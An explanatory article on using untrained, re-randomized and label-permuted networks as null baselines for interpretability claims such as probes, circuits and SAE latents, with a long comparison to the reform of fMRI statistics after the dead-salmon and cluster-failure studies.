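# Random-network and permutation baselines for testing mechanistic interpretability findings

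## What interpretability claims say, and why chance is the wrong comparison

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network by identifying what its parts do and how they combine to produce an output. They usually report finding something inside the network, such as a unit that responds to faces, a direction that stands for refusal, or a small sub-network that does arithmetic. Random-network and permutation baselines are control experiments for these findings. For a random-network baseline, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which cannot contain a learned mechanism. For a permutation baseline, the researcher shuffles part of the data, most often the labels. Both baselines estimate how much of the finding would have appeared even if there were nothing to find.

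### The parts of a network and five kinds of claim

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them step by step to improve the outputs. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations, and each position in the output list is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations still change with the input.

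Language models first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, later layers update the list at each position, partly through attention, which mixes in information from other positions. BERT-base, an older language model used in much of this research, keeps 768 numbers per token. These lists, called activations, can be pictured as points in a space of 768 dimensions, with distances and directions between them.

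Most findings in the field fall under one of five claims:

- A probe reads a property. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on a network's activations. Example: a linear probe on one layer predicts whether a film review is favourable.
- A unit is specialized. Example: one unit in an image network responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, a preference that researchers call selectivity.
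- A latent is a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a latent is one entry in that dictionary. Example: one latent is active only on legal text.
- A circuit performs a task. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components. Example: a few components suffice to complete "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
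- A direction steers behaviour. Example: adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests.

### Guessing and the null network

Each of these claims rests on a score, such as a probe's accuracy or the share of behaviour that a circuit reproduces, and a score means little without a comparison. Researchers usually compare it with chance, the score a guesser would get without looking at the activations, which is 50% for two equally common labels. Beating chance shows that the activations and the labels are related, but not where the relation came from.

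Researchers can compare an interpretability finding with a null model instead of with chance. A null model is a version of the system or the data that keeps chosen properties and destroys the one the claim is about. A null network is a neural network used as a null model and analysed by the same pipeline as the trained network. The simplest is an untrained network with the same architecture and freshly initialized weights.

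The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used 1,000 sentences from film reviews to train a linear probe on each layer of BERT to predict sentiment. It tested each probe on sentences the probe had not seen, then repeated the procedure with 100 randomly re-initialized copies of BERT. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. The comparison with guessing alone would have suggested that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

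Label permutation is a comparison against guessing. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the inputs, so any remaining link with the activations is due to chance. An untrained network keeps the link between input and label and removes only the learning. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of probes on a language model, distinguishes three controls. One shuffles the training labels, another uses a random matrix to reduce the activations to 64 numbers, and the third discards the model and uses character patterns in the text. According to the study, the random matrix does not give a chance baseline, because its output retains a compressed copy of the original information.

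Some methods have no chance level to compare against. Saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, are the classic example. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that hypotheses in the field lacked concrete null outcomes, and cited work by Adebayo and colleagues on these maps. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers re-initialized every weight in the network, and an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, often produced a similar one. The maps looked right because they highlighted edges, which people see as important.

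### Why an untrained network still carries information

A probe can find usable information in a network that has learned nothing, because random weights scramble an input without erasing it. For example, a layer without the non-linear rule multiplies its input x by a random matrix W. If W has at least as many rows as x has numbers, then (with probability one) the multiplication loses no information, and a linear probe on Wx can match any linear probe on x exactly. Even with far fewer rows, the multiplication approximately preserves distances within a set of points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The number of rows required grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

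ReLU complicates matters a little. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that random layers with ReLU also roughly preserve the geometry of the data, and that one can recover a layer's input from its output to a certain accuracy. They went further and argued that such layers pull points at small angles closer together than points at large angles, which would make random networks natural classifiers. That part was wrong. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, traced it to a sign error. For a layer of m units whose weights have variance 1/m, the expected squared distance between the outputs for x and y is

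½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖ ‖y‖ ψ(θ), with ψ(θ) = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π,

where θ is the angle between x and y. The function ψ rises from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 1 for opposite ones. Squared distances therefore end up between a quarter and a half of what they were, apart from a small error, and pairs at wide angles shrink the most. A random layer keeps the arrangement of the data, then, without sorting it into classes.

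Word identity passes through a language model most easily. An untrained model's embeddings are meaningless, but the same token gets the same embedding every time. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer with random weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They treat the squared distance between the two activation vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights where it is not zero, so a random draw has probability zero of producing a collision. The theorem shows that the input remains identifiable from the activations, but not that a linear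 probe can read it.

A linear probe can often recover labels from a randomized network, because the words alone nearly determine many labels. "Terrible" predicts an unfavourable review, and "the" is nearly always a determiner. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated its test with parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers scored above the randomized copies, because the embeddings already carried much of the part-of-speech information and the random layers preserved it. Similarly, in Pythia-160m, a small open language model, the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and still explained about 38% after a pass through randomized layers. Because these embeddings were trained, the comparison tested what the later layers added, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

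The leakage has limits. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in single activation dimensions, run on three trained models and on untrained versions of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the untrained models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. Of 175 features, none reached the threshold for discovery in untrained Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in untrained Mistral. The researchers attribute the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarity between input embeddings, which random projections preserve. The untrained models' results support the finding, but they also show that 0.5 would have been too low a baseline.

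A network's architecture adds structure even when its weights are random. A convolutional layer in an image network slides one small filter across the whole picture, so even a random filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. Pooling, which merges neighbouring activations, makes the result less sensitive to shifts of the image; Giryes and colleagues credit the proof to Bruna and colleagues. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Saxe and colleagues that shows how much such design choices matter. The ranking of architectures with random weights closely matched their ranking after training.

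Attention has a comparable effect, and in one case the mechanism can be fully described. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) took an untrained transformer, left out the embeddings that normally mark word order, and fed it random vectors, so the input contained no information about order. A small probe could still estimate each token's place in a sequence of 512, and its estimates improved as the number of layers grew. This happens because the causal mask limits each position to attending to itself and earlier positions. With small random weights, attention spreads almost evenly, so the output at position m is roughly an average of m random vectors. The variance of that average falls as 1/m, so position can be estimated from it.

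Neighbouring positions also average nearly the same vectors. If each position takes an even average of independent vectors, the cosine similarity between positions m and n (m < n) is about √(m/n), which gives 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 and 0.5 for positions 100 and 400. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that neighbouring positions are similar under a range of random initializations, from the first attention layer onwards. Anyone who found "position features" in a trained model of this kind would have to show that the features exceed what the causal mask produces without training.

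Finally, a probe can fit its labels simply because the representation has many dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 points in every possible way, provided the points don't all lie in one hyperplane. With BERT's 768 dimensions, a linear probe could therefore fit 769 reviews perfectly even if they were labelled by coin toss. Testing on new examples exposes this kind of fit, because the probe can't predict new coin tosses better than chance.

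Dirksen and colleagues proved that two random ReLU layers, if wide enough, will with high probability make two classes linearly separable, however complicated the original boundary between them. Each class may contain infinitely many points, as long as both are bounded and a gap separates them. Because the result covers whole regions, a probe that finds the separating boundary will also be right about new examples, even though the layers are random. The required width grows exponentially with the input dimension in the worst case, but much less for data with simple structure.

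Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, extended the guarantee to many unbounded classes and found a case where it fails. If one class occupies an infinitely long strip and the other occupies two parallel strips on either side of it, a random ReLU network of any fixed finite size separates them with probability zero. Theory therefore shows that random layers can expose a great deal, but a researcher who wants to know how much a particular architecture exposes for a particular label has to measure it.

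### A random layer that "detects" sentiment

The phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are enough to show the effect. We can code each phrase as two numbers, where x₁ is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and x₂ is 1 if "not" comes before it and −1 otherwise. "Good" and "not bad" are favourable. The four phrases form the corners of a square, with the favourable ones diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe on the inputs therefore gets at most three of the four right.

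Now project the two numbers onto three units with random weights, followed by ReLU. Suppose the draw gives

h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.7x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.4x₁ + 1.1x₂), h₃ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂).

| Phrase | x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | Favourable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| good | 1, −1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | yes |
| not bad | −1, 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | yes |
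| not good | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.3 | no |

A linear probe that computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ and answers "favourable" above 0.6 is right every time, whereas guessing would be right half the time. The probe also tolerates some noise, since an input of (0.8, −0.9), which is close to "good", scores 1.59. Yet the network's weights have nothing to do with sentiment, and only the probe was trained.

The four phrases are now four points in three dimensions that do not all lie in one plane, so a linear probe can recover any of the 16 ways of labelling them, not only sentiment. A random draw of three units can fail, for instance if all three output zero for both "bad" and "not bad", but failure is very unlikely with hundreds of units.

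### What a null network can and cannot settle

If a trained network clearly outscores its null networks, the result depends on training, which a comparison with chance cannot establish. If the trained network does not outscore them, it may still contain the information and use it, but the comparison provides no evidence that training put the information there.

Saying that a result "depends on training" is also broad, because training changes many things at once, including the overall size of the weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on trained Pythia models with SAEs on several random versions. Versions whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at its actual initialization did. A gap between a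 trained and an untrained network can therefore reflect the scale of the weights rather than a particular mechanism.

Passing the test also does not show that the proposed mechanism is the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such false findings "a low bar" and gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the output still follows X. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both pass perfectly, so comparing them with any number of random networks would not help to choose between them. An intervention that forces A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the B-only circuit, because the output becomes 1 when that circuit predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the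 same way, which leaves only the circuit with both components.

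## How brain imaging reformed its statistics

Neuroscientists encountered misleading baselines before interpretability researchers did. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels and measures changes in blood oxygen in each one, as an indirect sign of neural activity. Researchers compare the signal in two conditions, such as viewing faces and viewing houses, and usually run a separate statistical test on each voxel. From 2009 onwards, critics showed that common versions of this procedure could find effects in noise. Much of their evidence came from running an ordinary analysis on data that contained no effect, and null networks are based on the same idea.

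### A dead salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, in 10-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest.

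The search covered 8,064 voxels. A voxel counted as active if it belonged to a group of at least three voxels with p-values below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the photographs had no effect. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 25%.

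At a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests produce about eight false positives on average. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, this uncorrected threshold was the common standard in early fMRI work, where a scan could involve more than 100,000 tests. Many researchers still used uncorrected thresholds when the salmon was scanned. In the journal version of their study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 (74%) corrected for multiple comparisons, as did 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* (60%). At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 did.

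The salmon study's corrected analysis rightly found no active voxels in the dead fish, yet people often cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, attributes this misreading partly to the study's only picture of the results, which shows the voxels that appeared active before correction.

### Two error rates and two corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests made. For m independent tests, each with a false-positive probability of α, it equals

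1 − (1 − α)^m.

With α = 0.001 and m = 8,064, this comes to 0.9997, so a false positive somewhere is nearly certain.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate α by the number of tests m, and accepts a result only if p ≤ α/m. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive, which is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false positive probabilities. It is therefore at most m × α/m = α, whether or not the tests are independent. For the salmon, a 5% family-wise rate requires a p-value of at most about 0.000006.

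Such a strict threshold also removes many real effects. Researchers who can tolerate a few errors may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this share at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from the smallest, p₁, to the largest, pₘ.
2. Find the largest k for which pₖ ≤ kq/m.
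3. Declare the k smallest p-values significant.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.033, 0.038 and 0.40, and q is 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are then 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is the last to fall within its limit, so the procedure counts the first four as significant, including 0.033, which is above its limit. Bonferroni counts only 0.003 as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation.

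If no effect is real, every discovery is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Controlling either one therefore gives the same protection in a case like the salmon's. The two differ when some effects are real. Among 200 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 5%, a researcher should expect up to about ten false ones and can't tell which they are.

### Correlated tests and the largest statistic

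Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, partly because researchers blur the images before analysing them. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, calculated that after a commonly used amount of blurring, more than 90% of a voxel's signal comes from its surroundings. Testing fifty thousand voxels therefore creates far fewer than fifty thousand independent chances of error, so the Bonferroni correction is too strict.

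A permutation test can measure the overlap instead of assuming it away. Suppose a researcher compares 10 patients with 10 healthy people. If the groups do not differ, the labels "patient" and "healthy" are arbitrary, and any of the 184,756 ways of dividing the 20 people into two tens was equally likely. The researcher

1. computes the group difference at every voxel, as a t-statistic (the difference divided by its estimated uncertainty);
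2. reassigns the labels at random, recomputes the statistic at every voxel, and records only the largest value in the brain;
3. repeats the second step thousands of times; and
4. declares a voxel significant if its original statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

If there is no effect anywhere in the brain, a false positive occurs exactly when the largest statistic passes the threshold. That happens in about 5% of such studies, so the procedure controls the family-wise error rate.

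The permutation method also adapts to correlations between voxels, because each relabelling moves whole brains between groups and leaves those correlations intact. If all 8,064 voxels were copies of one another, the largest statistic would behave like a single test, and a normally distributed score would need to exceed only about 1.6 to be significant. If they were all independent, it would need to exceed about 4.4, which is close to the Bonferroni limit. Real brains fall between these extremes. The same method works for clusters if the researcher records the largest cluster after each relabelling. Units in a neural network are also correlated, so the idea applies to searches through them too.

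### Selecting and measuring on the same data

A correction for multiple tests limits how often noise passes the threshold, but it does not make the size of a surviving effect believable. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) began with correlations that seemed too high. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response to angry speech.

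Measurement error limits how high such correlations should be. If two traits have a true correlation r, the expected correlation between noisy measurements of them is

r × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second),

where reliability is roughly how well a measure agrees with itself on repetition. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and that of fMRI measures at about 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relation would then give an expected correlation of only about 0.74. They collected 274 significant correlations from 55 articles, and many exceeded this ceiling.

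To find out why, they asked the 55 teams behind the articles how they had chosen their voxels, and 53 answered. Twenty-eight had correlated every voxel with the behavioural score, kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. This is circular analysis, also called double dipping. The selection favours voxels where noise happened to strengthen the correlation, so the reported figure includes that noise.

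The effect can be very large in small samples. With 13 people, a correlation must be at least 0.80 in size to reach p < 0.001. Anyone who selects voxels at that threshold and averages their correlations will report at least 0.80, even if every voxel contains only noise. With 100 people, the minimum drops to about 0.32. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), a commentary on the survey, agreed that the published values were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. The arithmetic partly supports both explanations, since the threshold and sample size determine the amount of inflation, and using the same data to select voxels and estimate their correlations carries it into the reported result.

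Circular analysis can also produce an effect where none exists. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation with four conditions, A to D, in which A and B had the same true effect. Researchers selected a region because it responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at p < 0.01 because the selection had favoured voxels where noise raised the response to A. When the region was defined with separate data, the false difference disappeared. Vul and Pashler (2012) recount an earlier case in which Baker and colleagues applied a circular analysis of voxel preferences to voxels from the nasal cavity and found a variety of stable preferences there too.

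In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Researchers argued about how many conclusions the bias affected, but few disputed how it arises. Researchers can avoid it by selecting a region with one part of the data and measuring it with another, or by choosing the region in advance from anatomy.

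### Cluster failure

By 2016 most researchers corrected for multiple tests, but many used a correction whose assumptions didn't match their data. Testing voxels one at a time misses weak effects, so researchers usually tested clusters. A researcher picks a cluster-defining threshold, such as p = 0.01, and joins neighbouring voxels that pass it into clusters. A cluster is significant if it is so large that noise alone should produce one that size anywhere in the brain in only 5% of studies. Researchers usually calculated the required size with random field theory, a set of formulas for smooth random noise.

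Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three most common fMRI programs, SPM, FSL and AFNI, with 3 million analyses of real scans from healthy people resting without a task. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), describes the design. The researchers invented a task schedule, for example 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 of rest, and analysed each scan as though the volunteer had followed it. They then drew 20 or 40 people at random and looked either for activity in the whole group (a one-sample test) or for a difference between two random halves (a two-sample test). They did this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted the analyses with any significant result, which should have been about 5% of the total.

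Tests of single voxels had false-positive rates at or below 5%. Cluster tests with a threshold of 0.01 reached rates of 50% or more, and those with a threshold of 0.001 had much lower rates that were still usually above 5%. The 2015 version also tested a popular rule of thumb, which accepted any cluster of about 80 cubic millimetres at p < 0.001 and would have accepted the salmon's cluster of 81 cubic millimetres. The rule gave a false positive in 50–90% of analyses with four of the five software functions tested.

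The formulas assume that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve, and that smoothness is the same throughout the brain. In the real scans, the correlations had a much longer tail and smoothness varied, so noise formed large clusters more often than the formulas predicted. The permutation test, which takes these correlations from the data, had the correct error rate in every two-sample comparison but an incorrect one in some one-sample tests.

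The paper became famous for stating that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, as Reimers reported in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* (2016). Its authors later withdrew that sentence. Nichols gave a more careful estimate in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,600 papers. By the same estimate, about 13,000 papers made no correction at all. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out that an error rate of 70% means a 70% chance of at least one false positive, not that 70% of positive findings are false.

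Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the formulas. They argued that random field theory is meant to be accurate for clusters only at high thresholds, so its failure at 0.01 was already known. They repeated a two-sample analysis at the stricter threshold of 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. They also objected to using the same invented schedule for everyone. If all the scans share some drift, for instance while the scanner settles, and the schedule happens to match it, a one-sample test will detect a real signal, which means the data are not null.

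Their repeat analysis used voxels 3 millimetres wide, whereas SPM and FSL convert scans to 2-millimetre voxels by default. In a commentary on the dispute, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) varied only this setting in 47 resting scans. Smaller voxels lowered the corrected p-values in all 47, by more than half on average, even though interpolating to a smaller voxel size adds no information. A researcher could therefore make a result significant by choosing smaller voxels.

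Slotnick raised a more basic objection, that resting brains are active and so do not provide null data. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson answered in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017). The objection applies least to the two-sample tests, because comparing two random groups cancels out activity that everyone shares.

Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, then tested the criticisms of their schedules. They added two designs with longer rests and two pretend tasks, and randomized the timing for each person in one design. The false-positive rates did not fall, and if anything, randomized timing raised them slightly. The researchers also noted that the long-tailed correlations appear in scans of phantoms, inanimate objects used to test scanners, where resting thoughts cannot be the cause.

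The critics did have a valid objection about one-sample tests, however. Even permutation had produced too many false positives in these tests, and the 2018 study traced them to artefacts that appeared in the same places in many people. One artefact in the scans from Oulu was a signal from a large vein. After the researchers removed the artefacts with software trained on those scans and used two-sided tests, permutation gave the correct error rate. The same cleaning did not fix FSL's formula-based test. A stricter significance level did not fix the formulas either, because formulas that describe noise badly are least accurate at its extremes. Going from 5% to 1% should have removed 80% of the false positives, but it removed only about 30%.

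### Shuffles that keep the structure of the brain

Permuting people works because one person's brain is independent of another's. Some studies instead compare two maps of the same brain, such as the density of a chemical receptor and the strength of a brain rhythm across 400 regions. Neighbouring regions have similar values, so each map consists of a few broad patches, and two unrelated maps can correlate by chance. Shuffling the 400 values destroys the patches. The resulting correlations are close to zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so almost any real pair of maps looks significant by comparison.

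In a spin test, the researcher projects the surface of the brain onto a sphere, rotates one map by a random angle, and recomputes its correlation with the other map. The rotated map keeps its patches and is as smooth as before, but it no longer lines up with the anatomy. The p-value is the share of rotations that give a correlation at least as strong as the original.

The two tests can give very different results. *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* (Hansen, Cauzzo and colleagues, 2024) correlated seven measures of brain rhythms with how strongly each of 400 regions is connected to the brainstem. All seven correlations were larger than 0.5 in magnitude, and 0.5 is ten standard deviations from zero under the simple shuffle. The researchers name only the correlation with alpha rhythms (−0.71, p = 0.016) as surviving the spin test and correction for multiple tests.

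Brain networks need a different null model. Their nodes are regions and their edges are connections between regions, and a few hub regions have far more edges than the rest. Placing the edges at random would remove the hubs, so any property that depends on hubs would look unusual in the real brain. Degree-preserving rewiring avoids this by randomizing which regions are connected while keeping each region's number of edges (its degree). The researcher picks two edges at random, A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B unless one of those already exists, and repeats this many times.

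Random networks may need to preserve other properties besides degree. *Mapping neurotransmitter systems to the structural and functional organization* (Hansen, Shafiei and colleagues, 2022) found that connected brain regions have more similar mixtures of chemical receptors than unconnected ones. Distance alone could produce this result, because nearby regions have similar receptors and are also more likely to be connected. The study therefore used 10,000 random networks that preserved the number and lengths of the connections as well as the degrees. The difference remained, with p = 0.0001.

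A claim about both maps and networks may need two null models. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced brain structure-function tethering in transmodal cortex revealed by high-frequency eigenmodes*, asked whether slow, brain-wide patterns of spread along the wiring predict activity less well in regions that handle abstract thought than in sensory regions. They found a correlation of −0.557 between a region's place on the sensory-to-abstract axis and how well these patterns predicted its activity. They tested this correlation against 10,000 random rotations of the regions' positions, to check for accidental alignment between smooth maps, and against 10,000 random networks that kept only the positions and degrees, to check for the effect of hubs. It was stronger than chance in both tests (p < 0.0001).

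### How far practice changed

*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers published in 2017 and found uncorrected main results in 17 (4.4%). Carp's earlier survey of papers from 2007 to 2012 found that 41% reported no correction. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because two other surveys of papers from 2010 and 2011 found 19% and 6%. The choice of journals evidently makes a large difference. Still, Yeung's figure is the lowest of the four, and uncorrected main results had become rare by 2017.

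Cluster testing changed much less. Of 270 papers that used it, 142 (53%) used a cluster-defining threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't report one, compared with about 61% in an earlier survey. Only six used permutation. Among users of FSL, whose default threshold was 0.01, 23% used 0.001 or stricter, compared with 20% before. Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, barely a year after *Cluster failure*, so many of the studies must have been under way before it appeared. Going by these numbers, researchers usually seem to keep their software's default settings. Developers have since made permutation easier to use, and by 2018 it was available for all three major programs.

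### Problems that correction did not solve

Correction assumes that the researcher has settled on one analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 research teams scans of 108 people making gambling decisions and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams used the same sequence of steps. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant effect. Many of the teams' brain maps were similar before they applied thresholds, so part of the disagreement came from converting similar evidence into yes-or-no answers. A p-value from one team's analysis does not account for this variation between teams.

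Correction also cannot make up for a small sample. The median study in Yeung's survey had 33 participants, and in a sample of that size, two unrelated measures show a correlation stronger than 0.34 about 5% of the time. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) examined relations between brain and behaviour in about 50,000 people. The median absolute correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. Most earlier studies were too small to detect such weak correlations, except when noise exaggerated them.

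Low reliability also reduces the correlation a study can expect to observe. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites work by Elliott and colleagues in which people did the same social task in a scanner twice, months apart. The reliability of differences between people ranged from about 0.13 to 0.37, depending on the brain region. With a questionnaire of reliability 0.8, Vul's formula gives a maximum expected correlation of 0.32 to 0.54 across these regions, even if the underlying relation is perfect.

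Finally, a finding can be statistically sound and still be misinterpreted. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a brain region and concludes that a particular mental process was taking place. The reasoning works only if the region is seldom active otherwise. In a database of published experiments, Poldrack found that Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, was active in 19% of comparisons involving language and 8% of the others. Activity there would therefore raise the probability that language was involved from 50% to only 69%. The same calculation applies to a unit in a language model that responds to legal text. Before treating its activity as a sign of legal content, a researcher needs to know how often it is active on other text.

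## Ways to randomize a network, and what each one tests

Null networks differ in which properties of the original network they preserve, just as spin tests and simple shuffles preserve different properties of brain maps. Comparing against a null network tests only whether a finding depends on the properties the randomization destroyed, so researchers need to choose a randomization that destroys the property their claim is about.

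### Redrawing and shuffling the weights

The simplest null is an untrained network, which differs from a trained one in everything that training changes, including crude properties such as the overall size of the weights. Takehi and colleagues had reported that a language model can work out what a small network does from its weights alone. In a follow-up study, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) printed the weights of small networks as text and asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 what each network's task was. Ten of the networks were untrained, and Claude identified all ten as untrained. In some answers it cited the range of the weights, which is recognizable because PyTorch, a common software library, by default draws a layer's starting weights between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the layer's number of inputs. In another it cited biases (the constants added to each unit's input)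 that were exactly zero. The control showed that Claude did not name a task for every network it saw, but not that it could follow what trained weights compute.

Re-randomizing a network removes most such clues. Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with re-randomized versions, in which the random weights in each matrix have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A finding that disappears in the re-randomized network therefore depends on something beyond the scale of the weights.

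Redrawing weights from a normal distribution still loses the few very large weights that trained matrices often contain. Weight shuffling keeps them because it only moves the trained values to random positions within each layer. This removes the information about which weight connects which units.

Even shuffling does not fully preserve scale. If a trained matrix has its largest weights in one row, one unit responds strongly, and shuffling spreads those weights over many units. Shuffling also changes the matrix's eigenvalues, which matter in recurrent networks because activations pass through the same matrix repeatedly. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2026) used the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* as a recurrent network of 297 units and compared it with altered versions, including shuffled ones.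 The study followed standard practice and rescaled every matrix to the same spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

Rescaling the original and shuffled networks to the same spectral radius can make their weights differ in size, which the shuffle was meant to prevent. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (1, 0) has eigenvalues 2 and −2. Rearranging its entries into rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) changes the eigenvalues to 4 and 1. To give both matrices a spectral radius of 1, the researcher divides the first by two and the second by four, which leaves the shuffled network's weights half the size of the original's. Churchland and colleagues found that the differences between their networks closely followed the spectral radius before rescaling, so they could not attribute those differences to the wiring alone.

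### Undoing part of the training

When a claim concerns only part of a network, researchers can randomize just that part. In a language model, for example, they can keep the trained embeddings and randomize the layers after them, as in the place-name test on Pythia-160m. Using a fully untrained network as the baseline in that test would have credited the later layers with information that the embeddings supplied.

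Researchers can test a claim about a single block of layers by reinitializing that block's weights and keeping the trained weights everywhere else. If the finding survives, the block's learned weights were not responsible for it. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the later layers now receive activations unlike any they received during training, which alone can disrupt them. Reinitializing other blocks of the same size, one at a time, helps measure this general disruption.

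Another baseline is an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. It shares the trained network's initialization and includes whatever the network had learned by then. If a proposed mechanism explains an ability, it should become stronger as the ability develops. A mechanism that is complete long before the network can do the task is a poor explanation of that ability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends partly trained checkpoints, reinitialized blocks and random rotations as alternatives to randomizing the whole network.

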